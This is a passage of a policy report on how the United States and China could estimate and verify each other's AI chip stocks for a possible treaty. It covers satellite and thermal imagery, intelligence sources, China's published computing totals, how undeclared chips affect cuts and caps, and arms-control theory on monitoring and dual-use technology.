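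A government could also spread the chips over many small sites. If it used ten, each with an independent 20% chance of discovery, a searcher would have an 89% chance of finding at least one but would find only two on average. Finding one undeclared site may be enough to prove a violation, but a count would require finding all ten.

Chips in storage are even harder to detect because they use no power. Nvidia's 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025 would have had no heat signature. Stored chips cannot train a model, which limits the immediate danger, but a state could install them quickly if it decided to leave the treaty.

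### What a fab looks like from outside

Fabs are as large as data centers and just as hard to hide. Satellite images show when builders clear the land, how large the main building is, and when a new wing goes up. They also show supporting facilities, including substations, gas storage and water treatment. An analyst can use these images to judge roughly how many machines would fit inside and whether the owner is expanding. The bridge that SemiAnalysis described between two SMIC buildings is useful evidence of this kind.

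A fab's exterior reveals much less about its output. The same building can process wafers for car parts or for Ascend chips, and the owner can change the mix without any visible change outside. Yield isn't visible from outside either, so satellite images of SMIC's fabs can't show whether McGuire's generous or pessimistic assumptions are right.

Reports of fabs linked to Huawei have relied heavily on sources other than satellite images. In August 2023, Bloomberg reported that the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, had warned that Huawei was building a network of secret fabs under other companies' names. Huawei had reportedly acquired at least two plants and was building at least three more. In May 2025, the *Financial Times* published satellite images of three sites in the Guanlan district of Shenzhen, built since 2022 in a similar style. People familiar with the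 plants told the newspaper that Huawei ran one, to make 7-nanometer phone and Ascend processors, while the toolmaker SiCarrier and the memory maker SwaySure ran the other two.

The images showed that the plants existed and how fast they had grown, but not how many working dies they would produce. The newspaper needed human sources to learn who ran the plants and what they were for. The US government had already put SwaySure under export restrictions in December 2024, five months before the story appeared, so public evidence probably understates what Washington knows about which plants exist. It is also a poor guide to whether Washington knows their yields.

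### Heat, electricity and paperwork

Thermal cameras might help show whether a finished building is running, which is hard to tell from daylight images. SatVu launched its HotSat-2 satellite in March 2026, with pixels 3.5 meters across. The Federation suggests that it could pick up heat from roofs, chillers and substations, but this is still a proposal for research. Converting temperature into megawatts would also be difficult where cooling towers carry away much of the heat as water vapor.

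Heat is less informative for fabs than for data centers. A fab uses a great deal of power to keep its air clean and at a constant temperature day and night, however many wafers it is processing. A warm roof would suggest that the plant is operating, but analysts couldn't use it to estimate the share of good wafers, because good and bad wafers produce the same heat.

Electricity meters would be more exact than either kind of image, but outsiders don't have the readings, which the Chinese government and its grid companies hold. Even a perfect reading would leave some doubt about the number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that data centers use 60% to 80% of their capacity on average, which would be 102 to 136 MW at Horinger. A low reading could mean either that chips were idle or that Huawei had never installed them.

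Procurement records can supply some of the information that imagery misses. Import data and toolmakers' sales show which machines a country has bought, and construction tenders or environmental filings may give a plant's planned capacity. These records are most useful as evidence of planned production. A fab planned for 20,000 wafers a month may run at half that rate for years while its engineers try to get the process working.

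### Intercepts, insiders and teardowns

Intercepted communications could reveal a fab's wafer starts and yields, which images cannot show. Managers track these figures every day, so a spy agency that could read their reports would not need to model the fab's output. In 2014, the *New York Times* and *Der Spiegel* reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the US National Security Agency had broken into servers at Huawei's headquarters and obtained internal emails. It is not publicly known whether the agency has comparable access to Huawei or SMIC today. China also collects intelligence on American companies.

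Such access is a weak basis for a treaty even where it exists. The United States could not show China an intercepted yield report to support an accusation without risking exposure of its source, and China could call the report a forgery. The 1972 protections also would not cover a break-in at a company's servers.

People who have worked inside a secret program can reveal what is happening inside its buildings. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons program largely from Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who defected to Britain in 1989, although satellites could photograph its institutes for years before that. Insiders can also be wrong or dishonest. An Iraqi exile known as Curveball described mobile weapons laboratories that did not exist, and the United States cited them in its case for invading Iraq. Even an honest fab engineer might know one plant's yield well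 but not what the company makes elsewhere.

Teardowns are the most reliable of these methods for what they cover. They revealed TSMC dies in Huawei's chips when trade records had not, and anyone with another copy of the chip can repeat the work. But examining one chip doesn't show how many others exist.

A large sample of chips might, if Huawei numbered them in order. Allied statisticians used this idea in the Second World War to estimate German tank production:

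Total made ≈ highest serial number seen × (1 + 1 ÷ number of items seen) − 1

If 20 chips were chosen at random and the highest serial number among them was 400,000, the estimate of total production would be about 420,000. For August 1942, the Allies' estimate of German tank production was 327 from serial numbers and 1,550 from conventional intelligence. German records later showed 342. A company that knew about the method could defeat it by assigning serial numbers at random, and a foreign agency would struggle to get a random sample of chips from Chinese data centers.

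### The China AI Power Report Act

Some members of Congress want the government to regularly publish an estimate based on what it knows. The *China AI Power Report Act*, which Republican Jon Husted and Democrat Mark Warner introduced in the Senate in August 2026, would require the Secretaries of Commerce and State to produce one. The first report would be due 180 days after the bill became law, followed by annual reports for three years.

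The bill would require a report containing almost every number in the production formulas. For chip designers such as Huawei and Cambricon, the report would have to give the number and types of AI chips made in the past year, a projection for the next, and the foundries that make them. For fabs, it would give monthly capacity at 16 nanometers and below, the share that goes to AI chips, the yield at each plant, and the types, quantity and origin of the machines. It would give similar figures for memory plants. It would also cover diverted American chips and the locations and power capacity of AI data centers.

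Much of this could go into a classified annex. The public part would have to include the past year's chip output and the projection, but only as far as protecting intelligence sources allows. The bill also requires the Secretaries to list Chinese figures beside American and allied ones where they can, which would give Congress both in a single document.

The bill has not become law. AIP's *China AI Power Report Act of 2026* (2026) records only its introduction on August 7, and IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026) describes it as one of four bills two senators introduced together. An earlier version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *China AI Power Report Act* (2025), dates from November 2025. FDD Action's *Support AI Overwatch Act, Other Key National Security Bills at HFAC Markup* (2026) places that version on a committee's agenda in January, and the Uyghur Human Rights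 Project's *China AI Power Report Act (H.R.6275)* lists it as pending in the House. The House bill's sponsor, James Moylan, also tried to add the same requirement to the annual defense bill through the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse.

The government already has some estimates. The bill tells the Secretaries to draw on existing intelligence products, and the Commerce Department had already given Congress a figure for Huawei in 2025. Legislators lack a figure that comes out regularly and has a stated method. They might want one because the administration's figures for Huawei in June and December 2025 differed sharply.

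The bill also doesn't show that the government can measure yields at each Chinese fab. Congress can require a number that no one knows, and officials could comply with a wide range or a guess. They can also consult research organizations and news outlets, so an official estimate might rest on the same few analyses as the public estimates.

Publishing a US estimate of Chinese chip output would put the United States at a disadvantage if the two countries later negotiated a count. China knows its own output, so it could work out how much the United States was missing. If the estimate were 300,000 chips too low, China would know that it could probably leave that many out of a declaration without raising suspicion.

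## What China can see of American chips, and why it may prefer secrecy

Officials in Beijing can use the same company accounts, supplier figures and price estimates that outside analysts use to count American chips. They can also watch American data centers being built. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues argue that a state can learn the broad outline of another's investment in computing and power without its cooperation, but cannot reliably learn what the computers are doing.

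### What Beijing can observe

There are many public records of American data centers, because builders need permits for cooling towers, generators and turbines, and utilities publish plans for new substations. The permits can be precise enough to check an estimate made from satellite images, as they were for Google's building in Omaha. Local reporters and residents often add details, as do court records, such as the indictment that gave a dollar value for the servers allegedly diverted from Supermicro. China also has its own high-resolution satellites, including the commercial Jilin-1 fleet.

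This evidence is still incomplete. Even if all 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks were American, more than a third of American computing power would be outside them.

Chinese companies make parts for American AI systems, which gives Beijing a source of information that Washington lacks on Huawei. Innolight and Eoptolink sell optical transceivers, which carry data between racks, to American buyers, and Victory Giant makes circuit boards for Nvidia's servers. Foxconn Industrial Internet, a subsidiary of a Taiwanese company, assembles AI servers and is listed in Shanghai. All four publish accounts under mainland rules. A 2017 law obliges Chinese organizations to assist state intelligence work, so the government could ask for their order books. Estimating the number of chips from those orders would be imprecise, because the number of transceivers per chip depends on how the buyer lays out its network.

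Public indictments also allege theft. In March 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing files on the company's AI data centers, including details of its TPU chips, while secretly working with Chinese companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026. In an older case, prosecutors accused the Chinese memory maker Fujian Jinhua and its Taiwanese partner UMC of stealing Micron's memory technology. UMC pleaded guilty, but a judge acquitted Jinhua in 2024. Both cases were about designs and manufacturing methods, and Beijing could not work out from these how many chips Google or Micron had made.

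### What it cannot check

Beijing cannot confirm that the American records are complete, and American law gives it a specific reason to doubt that they are. The Securities Exchange Act requires listed companies to keep accurate books, but Section 13(b)(3) exempts anyone cooperating with a federal agency on national security if the agency's head has issued a written directive under the president's authority. Each directive expires after a year unless the agency renews it. The agencies report on the directives to the congressional intelligence committees, but the public does not learn which companies have received one.

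A large deception, such as hiding a million chips, would still be difficult because Nvidia, TSMC, the Korean memory makers and the server assemblers would all have to leave out matching amounts. A small one is easier to imagine, since 50,000 missing chips would be far smaller than the error in any outside estimate.

Chips for classified programs may appear in company accounts while their location and use stay secret. In November 2025 Amazon announced that it would spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing for federal agencies. The plan adds nearly 1.3 gigawatts across its government cloud regions, including those for secret and top-secret work. If the new sites were as efficient as Colossus 2, they could power about 1.5 million H100e, not much less than ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million for all the chips inside China. Beijing can read the announcement and perhaps photograph the buildings,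 but it can't see which chips Amazon installs or how much of the capacity is used for secret work.

Chinese inspectors also cannot enter the plants that make American-designed chips. Most of those plants are in Taiwan. China claims Taiwan as its territory but has no official dealings with its government, so it can't ask Taiwanese regulators to vouch for TSMC's wafer count. In the United States, the Defense Department accredits foundries to make chips for sensitive military systems. Those foundries mostly use older processes and probably add little to the AI chip total, but China would have to take the US government's word for that.

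### China's official computing totals

The Chinese government regularly publishes a national total for AI computing power. In August 2025 Xiong Jijun, a vice minister of industry and information technology, said the total had reached 788 EFLOPS at the end of June, according to Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025). One EFLOPS is a billion billion operations per second.

The National Data Administration, a separate agency, gives a figure of 1,590 EFLOPS for the end of 2025 in its *Digital China Development Report*. *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (Gao, 2026) specifies that the unit is 16-bit operations, so on paper the total is equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s. If the unit were 8-bit operations, the equivalent would be half that number.

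Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) and Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) give the ministry's later totals. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports a competing figure for June 2026 from the National Institute of Data Development. All conversions below assume 16-bit operations and use the H100's standard 16-bit speed of about 989 trillion operations per second.

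| Date | Body that gave the figure | EFLOPS | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Industry ministry | 788 | 0.80 million |
| December 2025 | National Data Administration | 1,590 | 1.61 million |
| March 2026 | Industry ministry | 1,882 | 1.90 million |
| June 2026 | Industry ministry | 2,185 | 2.21 million |
| June 2026 | National Institute of Data Development | 2,400 | 2.43 million |

The two figures for June 2026 differ by about 217,000 H100e, roughly a quarter of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make that year. China's negotiators would have to decide which figure to declare.

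These totals can't be converted into a number of chips without knowing which chips they cover. At the rates ChinaTalk uses, 1,590 EFLOPS could be 1.6 million H100s, 2.1 million Ascend 910Cs or 10.7 million H20s. The National Data Administration also counted 42 clusters of about 10,000 chips or more, which implies at least 420,000 chips but doesn't account for most of the total. It is also unclear how officials rate each chip. Nvidia advertises a second 16-bit speed for the H100 that is twice the standard one, but it applies only when the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zeros. If data centers report speeds of this kind, the real total could be as little as half the published one.

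The series also has a break. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) cites a ministry figure of only 90 EFLOPS for the end of 2024, six months before the 788 EFLOPS figure. China can't have expanded its computing power almost ninefold in half a year. The older figure probably counted 32-bit operations, which AI chips perform much more slowly than lower-precision ones. Gu reports that the research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur put the 2024 total at 725 EFLOPS, which fits the newer series.

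Changes in the total are a rough check on production estimates. Between June and December 2025 the total rose by about 810,000 H100e, more than the top of Epoch AI's range for Huawei's output for all of 2025. Smuggled chips and chips from other Chinese designers would explain some of the difference. Companies may also have switched on hardware they bought earlier, or officials may have started counting more facilities.

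In the first half of 2026, the rise was about 600,000 H100e using the ministry's June figure, or about 820,000 using the institute's. The ministry-based estimate is consistent with the 1.1 million to 1.3 million H100e that Chinese designers might produce in the full year, since it is about half that amount, but it relies on a December figure from a different agency.

Some local figures are public too. Guizhou province had more than 150 EFLOPS of computing power in 2025, over 90% of it for AI, according to China Daily (2026). Sun (2026), in the statistics bureau's newspaper, describes a data center under construction in Qingyang that will have about 8,800 racks and 108 EFLOPS. An outside analyst could compare a figure like that with the site's cooling equipment. Sun also gives the official count of chips made in China in the first half of 2026, 279.8 billion, but it covers integrated circuits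 of every kind and doesn't show how many were AI chips.

The government's own information is improving. Its national computing platform monitors 1,129 facilities, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports that the industry ministry announced in September 2026 that it had achieved coordinated monitoring nationwide. The monitoring is meant to match spare capacity with users, but a treaty register would need much of the same data.

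No American agency appears to publish a total comparable to China's figure for its national stock. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI would have had companies report the location and power of their largest computing clusters to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. American companies reveal a lot about production, while China publishes little about it.

### Why the weaker side keeps its numbers secret

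China is much more guarded about weapons. Its officials have argued since the early 1990s that military openness should not reduce any country's security, and that the countries with the largest and most advanced arsenals should disclose theirs first. Wu Riqiang, a Chinese arms control scholar, traces this position in a chapter of the Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking*.

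China's position has changed little. The State Council Information Office's white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) says transparency should be voluntary and treats openness about intentions as more useful than openness about numbers. It presents China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first as the most practical form of transparency. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), a report to the treaty's 2026 review conference, also warns that "inappropriate transparency may also undermine strategic stability."

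Chinese scholars are blunter about who benefits from transparency. *China's Emerging Debate on Military Transparency* (Kardon, 2010) reports that Lu Yin, a researcher at China's National Defense University, argued in 2009 that strong countries use transparency to pressure and even bully weak ones. When Washington announced in 2010 that it had 5,113 nuclear warheads, many analysts saw this as an attempt to pressure China to do the same, according to *Transparency Conceals Fear* (Teng, 2010). A fellow at the China Institute of International Studies, writing in *Beijing Review* (2012), cited the old story of a general who saved an undefended fortress by making the enemy suspect an ambush.

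Wu explains that China had a small arsenal and no very quiet submarines to keep some of its missiles safe, so it relied on an enemy's doubt that a first strike would destroy everything. An attacker that had located 200 warheads would still hesitate unless it knew there were only 200. The United States could safely reveal its total because enough of its much larger force would survive a first strike. On this reasoning, China could safely disclose a rough ceiling but not exact numbers or locations, and Wu recommends that it publish a ceiling of 300 or 500 warheads.

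According to Wu, Western scholars reply that military forces take years to change, while intentions can change quickly and governments can lie about them. Secrecy also has drawbacks for the country that practices it. The Diplomat's *China's Nuclear Modernization and the End of Nuclear Opacity* (2014) argues that a lack of information encourages alarmist reports about China's arsenal. Wu concedes that some foreign scholars resist cuts to their own countries' arsenals because they wrongly suspect China of hiding many more weapons.

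China's later buildup has made the official position harder to defend. The Pentagon now estimates that China has more than 600 warheads, which exceeds both of the ceilings Wu suggested. The 2025 white paper gives only a limited view of the reasons for the buildup, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025).

Some Chinese experts have pushed for more openness. Yang Chengjun sees excessive secrecy as a sign of weak confidence, and Li Bin expects China to rely less on hiding the number of its weapons as they become harder to find and destroy. Kardon noticed in 2010 that the traditional argument starts to favor disclosure once a country is strong enough to deter others by showing what it has. China had begun to publicize its exercises and weapons tests, though it preferred parades and scripted displays to detailed figures.

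China has also accepted foreign inspectors when a treaty required it. According to China's State Council Information Office, the country had received 701 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites. Wu writes that China had been more cautious about inspections than the United States during the negotiations. Afterward, the US Senate attached conditions to inspections, while Chinese officials and companies welcomed the inspectors. These inspections are the most relevant precedent for chip plants, which are also commercial factories with secrets to protect.

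### What a chip declaration could give away

Official Chinese statements offer little direct guidance on chips. The white paper's section on AI covers military uses and contains no proposal to count chips or computing power. On nuclear disarmament, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that verification should be balanced and nondiscriminatory, and that governments should design it for a specific treaty instead of adopting a universal template.

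Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, signed a September 2024 statement from a meeting in Venice that called for research into verification. The signers hoped states could eventually check one another's safety claims, including declarations of large training runs. Checking these claims would require evidence about how chips are used, but the statement did not propose a national chip count.

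We can therefore only infer how Beijing would apply its nuclear argument to chips. The military part applies poorly, since knowing how many chips China has would not help an enemy destroy them. The economic danger is more immediate, because the United States is trying to cut off the machines and parts that China needs to make more chips.

Even one production figure could help it do so. Suppose China declared that Huawei had made 430,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026, which is Epoch AI's estimate. With eight memory stacks per chip and an 80% packaging yield, Huawei would have used 4.3 million stacks of HBM. If American officials believed that only 2.8 million foreign stacks remained at the start of the year, and that Chinese-made HBM had gone into other chips, they would know to look for another 1.5 million stacks and for whoever sold them.

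A declaration for each plant would reveal more. A list of machines would show Washington which spare parts and repair services to ask the Dutch and Japanese governments to block. Yields would show which production step was holding Huawei back. China has already lost a supply route because a teardown exposed the TSMC dies in Huawei's chips.

Disclosing the total could hurt China whether it was high or low. ChinaTalk argues that without a credible number, Americans can only guess whether export controls are working. A low number would give Washington a reason to keep the controls, and a high one might lead it to restrict more equipment.

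Uncertainty may already have helped China, since the White House reportedly considered very high estimates of Huawei's output before it approved H200 sales. An accurate Chinese declaration might have weakened the case for selling. But officials who overestimate Huawei's output could also tighten controls, and Beijing would have no credible figure to correct them with.

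## How errors in the count change what an agreement delivers

A poor count of chips would undermine some agreements less than others. Under one simple proposal, the United States and China would each destroy the same share of their AI chips once AI reaches a certain level of capability. Inspectors can watch a machine crush a chip, but they would struggle to confirm that a working chip was being used only for permitted research. Both countries would give up a lot by destroying chips, because even old ones have civilian uses, unlike surplus nuclear warheads.

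Each government would first need to know roughly how many chips the other has. Supporters of an agreement expect intelligence agencies to get within about 5%, partly because they expect governments to start hiding chips only late, which should leave ordinary business records to check. Skeptics reply that SemiAnalysis's and Bloomberg's estimates differ by 50% on Huawei's 2025 output alone, and that the agencies may do no better than independent researchers. Part of that gap may come from confusing dies with chips, but Huawei's reported revenue suggests the real uncertainty could be wider than 50%.

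### What remains after a cut

Suppose a treaty requires each side to destroy a share c of its chips, and one side leaves a share u of its real stock undeclared. That side keeps all of its undeclared chips and the permitted part of the rest:

Share remaining = (1 − u)(1 − c) + u = (1 − c) + uc

The last term, uc, is the excess over what the treaty intended. It matters more as the cut gets deeper, because the intended remainder shrinks while the hidden chips stay:

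| Cut | Intended remainder | Remainder if 5% is undeclared | Remainder if 30% is undeclared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 52.5% | 65% |
| 90% | 10% | 14.5% | 37% |
| 99% | 1% | 6% | 30.7% |

If one side hides 5% of its chips, a 50% cut leaves it with only 5% more chips than the treaty allows. A 90% cut leaves it with 45% more, and a 99% cut leaves it with about six times the allowed number.

A 5% margin of error can also let a state hide more than 5% of its stock. Suppose American agencies estimate China's stock at 2 million H100e, give or take 5%. They could not challenge a declaration of 1.9 million. If China really had 2.1 million, it could hide 200,000, or 9.5% of its stock. After a 90% cut to the declared stock, it would still have 18.6% of its real stock. With a 50% margin, China could have 3 million, declare 1 million, and keep 70% after the same cut. These are worst cases, since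 China would have to know that the American estimate was too low.

Hidden chips are also worth less than declared ones, because their owner has to power them without attracting attention and cannot openly repair or replace them. Unless a secret plant is making more, the hidden stock wears out within several years.

### Relative and absolute error

Epoch AI puts 2026 output at 23 million H100e for Nvidia and 880,000 for Huawei. A 5% error in the Nvidia figure would be 1.15 million H100e, which is more than the 440,000 H100e from a 50% error in the Huawei figure.

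For the two errors to be equal in H100e, Beijing would have to know Nvidia's output about 26 times as precisely as Washington knows Huawei's. If Washington's error were 50%, Beijing's would have to be 1.9%. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, where Huawei's output would be 6% of Nvidia's, Beijing would have to be about 17 times as precise as Washington.

Public methods have errors much larger than 1.9%. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate for Blackwell chips was about 15% too low. The same percentage of Nvidia's 2026 output would be 3.45 million H100e, nearly four times Huawei's output that year.

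The United States, whose chip production is better known, therefore has more room to hide computing power within the margin of error. It might not be able to use all of that room, because many companies, several of them foreign, would have to falsify matching records. Huawei could divert chips with help from fewer firms, most of them Chinese. Treating the whole US margin as hidden chips would probably overestimate the danger, but a Chinese negotiator would have difficulty proving that to colleagues in Beijing.

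### Ceilings, cuts and production caps

The error that matters most depends on what the treaty limits. Suppose the United States has 20 million H100e and China has 2 million. These stocks are invented, but a ratio of ten to one is plausible, since customs data imply that the United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China. Suppose also that the United States hides 5% of its stock and China hides 30%:

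| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared chips | 1 million H100e | 600,000 H100e |
| Total under an equal ceiling of 1 million | 2 million | 1.6 million |
| Total after a 90% cut | 2.9 million instead of 2 million | 740,000 instead of 200,000 |

Under an equal ceiling, the number of chips hidden matters more than the share of stock hidden, because both sides have the same allowance and every hidden chip adds to it. Hiding a million chips would give the United States twice the permitted total, while China's hidden chips would put it 60% over, even though China hid a much larger share of its stock. A higher ceiling would make both errors less serious. With a ceiling of 10 million, China could declare everything it owned and still be under the limit, and the hidden million would put the United States only 10% over.

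After proportional cuts, the ratio of American to Chinese chips depends on the two countries' relative errors. If both were honest, the American lead would stay at ten to one. In the example it falls to about four to one, because China kept a larger share of its chips than the United States did. An American official could correctly complain that China had erased most of its disadvantage by cheating, and a Chinese official could correctly answer that the hidden American chips alone were five times what China was supposed to have left.

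Which complaint is more serious depends on what the treaty aims to prevent. If each government mainly fears falling behind, the ratio is a reasonable measure. If they fear that someone will secretly train a dangerous model, the absolute amount matters more, since training one takes the same computing power in either country. A secret project that needed 100,000 H100e would require 5% of China's stock in this example and 0.5% of America's.

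Compliance with a cap on new production doesn't depend on the opening stock, so inspectors have to measure only each year's output. If the cap froze Nvidia's and Huawei's production at 2026 levels, the same 5% and 50% errors would allow the US to hide up to 1.15 million H100e a year and China up to 440,000. After three years, the hidden totals could reach 3.45 million and 1.32 million.

An equal cap would reverse this, making poor visibility into Chinese production the larger problem. If each country could make only 880,000 H100e a year, a 5% error on the American side would be 44,000, while a 50% error on the Chinese side would still be 440,000. This assumes that the percentages stay the same after American production falls by 96%. They might not, because inspectors would also have to check that the idle plants were really idle.

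Beijing might still dislike an equal production cap, since the American lead of 18 million H100e would shrink only as older chips were retired. A complete halt would be simpler to check than either kind of cap, because any new AI chip would be a violation and nobody would need to estimate output.

### When monitoring exposes a state to attack

Closer inspection would reduce all of these errors, but governments often don't agree to it even when both want a deal. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain why, using a model in which one state may secretly arm and another tries to deter it. The first state decides whether to admit monitors. The second can offer concessions in return for restraint, or take costly action such as war, sanctions or building more weapons of its own.

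The arming state will keep its promise only if cheating is likely enough to cost it the benefits of the deal. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to future gains, the condition is:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that monitors detect an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the two states' combined gain from a deal, G is how much better off the cheater is if it succeeds than if it is caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

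Suppose λ is 20%, S is 4, G is 15 and k is 1, in arbitrary units. The temptation is then 2, and monitors need at least a 37.5% chance of detecting the effort each period. If G, the advantage from cheating, rises to 20, they need about 69%. Imperfect monitoring can therefore support a deal, but it has to improve as that advantage grows. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons matter more when the other side has none. Similarly, hidden chips matter more after a 99% cut, because the other side has few left.

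Monitoring also has an upper limit. Inspectors may learn things that would help their own government in a war or an arms race. If they learn too much, that government may gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the deal, so the inspected state will refuse to admit them. A deal is possible only if enough monitoring to deter cheating would still leave the inspected state safe. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results hold when both states can arm.

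Their historical cases show both limits. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, partly because the office that had hidden those programs also guarded Saddam Hussein. In the 1920s and 1930s the great powers limited battleships, which spies could see under construction, but not aircraft, which came from factories that also served civilian customers. Britain opposed inspections because they would have shown how low its military stocks were. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites anywhere and at any time, then decided it couldn't accept the same inspections at home. These cases support the theory, but nobody can test the claim that Iraq would have accepted inspections if they had posed no danger to Saddam.

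Coe and Vaynman count sanctions among the harmful actions a rival might take, so in this respect their theory fits chips well, even though China's chip total would be of little use to an enemy planning an attack. A Chinese declaration would be dangerous in their sense if it helped Washington find and cut off a supplier of memory. American designers face a different risk, that Chinese inspectors would learn how to make better chips.

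The naval example also fits, but only for part of the supply chain. Like a shipyard, a fab is large, takes years to build and is hard to hide. A finished chip is more like a 1930s aircraft, which could serve civilian or military purposes. This is a reason to monitor production rather than search for finished chips.

The model fits less well on the kind of error involved, because it assumes that monitors may miss cheating but never accuse an honest state. Outside estimates of chip output can be wrong in either direction, so Washington might punish China for hiding chips that never existed. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that a deal is harder to sustain as false accusations become more likely, because a state that obeys may be punished anyway. With estimates of Huawei's output, false accusations could be as serious a problem as undetected cheating.

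They also assume that a state's success in arming becomes known immediately, because the state wants to use its new power in bargaining. But a government that trained a powerful model on hidden chips might prefer to use the model secretly.

In a footnote, Coe and Vaynman consider how the interwar powers could have avoided the trade-off by banning all mechanized vehicles, civilian and military. Inspectors would not have needed to tell tractors from tanks, but every economy would have lost its tractors. A chip agreement that destroyed most accelerators would similarly avoid questions about their use, but economies would lose the civilian uses of those chips.

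In *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends but does not predict, the United States and China make almost all AI computing power visible to each other. Each could also destroy the other's chips, but would lose its own by doing so. A July 2026 critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that this would give each government's main rival the means to cripple its economy. The country that depended less on AI chips might even gain by destroying both countries' chips.

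Nuclear deterrence works in a similar way, and the threat of retaliation might keep both sides from using this power. The critique's objection is that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas experts would probably disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous enough to justify an attack. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the plan is transparent enough but may not be secure enough.

Even this much openness would not remove the counting problem. Friedman writes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan seeks declarations covering about 99% of the world's AI computing power, and that the parties would still have to trust each other's opening figures. If the two invented stocks above made up the world's total, the undeclared 1% would be 220,000 H100e, or 11% of China's stock if all of it were in China.

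### Whether chips are too dual-use to limit

Most arms control covers technology that also has civilian uses, so civilian uses alone cannot explain why some agreements fail. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, look at how easily an observer can tell the military version of a technology from the civilian one, and how widely armed forces and businesses use it. Inspectors need more access when the two versions look alike, and that access reveals more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used.

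They applied this to 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian versions are easy to tell apart | Few obstacles, as with long-range missiles after 1970 | Satellites, spies or restricted inspections can suffice, as with warships and combat aircraft |
| Versions are hard to tell apart | States may accept intrusive inspections, as with nuclear fuel | The "dead zone," as with cyber weapons and anti-satellite weapons |

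Negotiators in the dead zone need intrusive inspections but can't safely allow them. In the late 1970s, the Soviet Union wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle, because a craft that can repair a satellite can also disable one. The Americans refused, but struggled to prove that the shuttle was harmless. Vaynman and Volpe found only one agreement in the five dead-zone cases, the Biological Weapons Convention, and it had serious verification problems.

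They expect AI to belong there too. Their argument is mainly about software, since a military AI system may look the same as a civilian one unless inspectors can examine its inner workings. They left components such as microprocessors out of their study because a component is not a weapon by itself, so the history they collected is only indirect evidence about chips.

Their pessimism seems justified for a treaty on how states use chips. The same Nvidia processor can run a chatbot or plan an air strike, and its data center may serve both civilian and military customers. A treaty that only counted chips would be easier to verify, because inspectors would need to know only whether a chip was an AI chip, not whether it was military. That would move the problem toward the upper right of the table, where states have reached agreements by restricting what inspectors could see. For example, the 1990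 treaty on conventional forces in Europe let inspectors verify limits on tanks and combat aircraft, but restricted when and where they could go.

A treaty's definition of an AI chip would need revision as designs changed. Negotiators might define an AI chip by its high-bandwidth memory, for example, but Huawei's 950PR probably doesn't use any. Vaynman and Volpe found that the distinction between military and civilian technology also shifted over a decade, becoming clearer for rockets and less clear in space.

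Counting chips would disclose less than monitoring their use, but an inspector who checked SMIC's output would still see lines that make phone processors as well as Ascends. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) warns that better analysis can make the disclosure problem worse at large AI clusters. Software that helps inspectors find a hidden training run could also help them work out a laboratory's schedule from its routine reports. The inspected state would then release less data, its rival would become less certain, and the rival's domestic critics would demand more access.

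Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, adds that governments have to decide politically how much uncertainty to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven, but neither number was based on seismology. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

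For a chip treaty, the equivalent decision would be how much a rival may have left after a cut. If r is the largest share a government will tolerate, the residual formula gives the largest hidden share that it can overlook:

u = (r − (1 − c)) ÷ c

With a 90% cut, a government that would tolerate a rival keeping 12% of its chips can accept a count that misses at most 2.2% of them. If it would tolerate 20%, the count can miss up to 11%. An opponent of the treaty could therefore make it much harder to verify by persuading legislators to accept no more than 12%.

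## Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal and the Soviet refusal

In 1955 the United States and the Soviet Union could see similarly unequal amounts of each other. Soviet officials could find most American bases from maps, newspapers and published reports, while the Soviet government closed much of its territory to foreigners. That July, at a summit in Geneva with the leaders of the Soviet Union, Britain and France, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed giving the two countries an equal view of each other.

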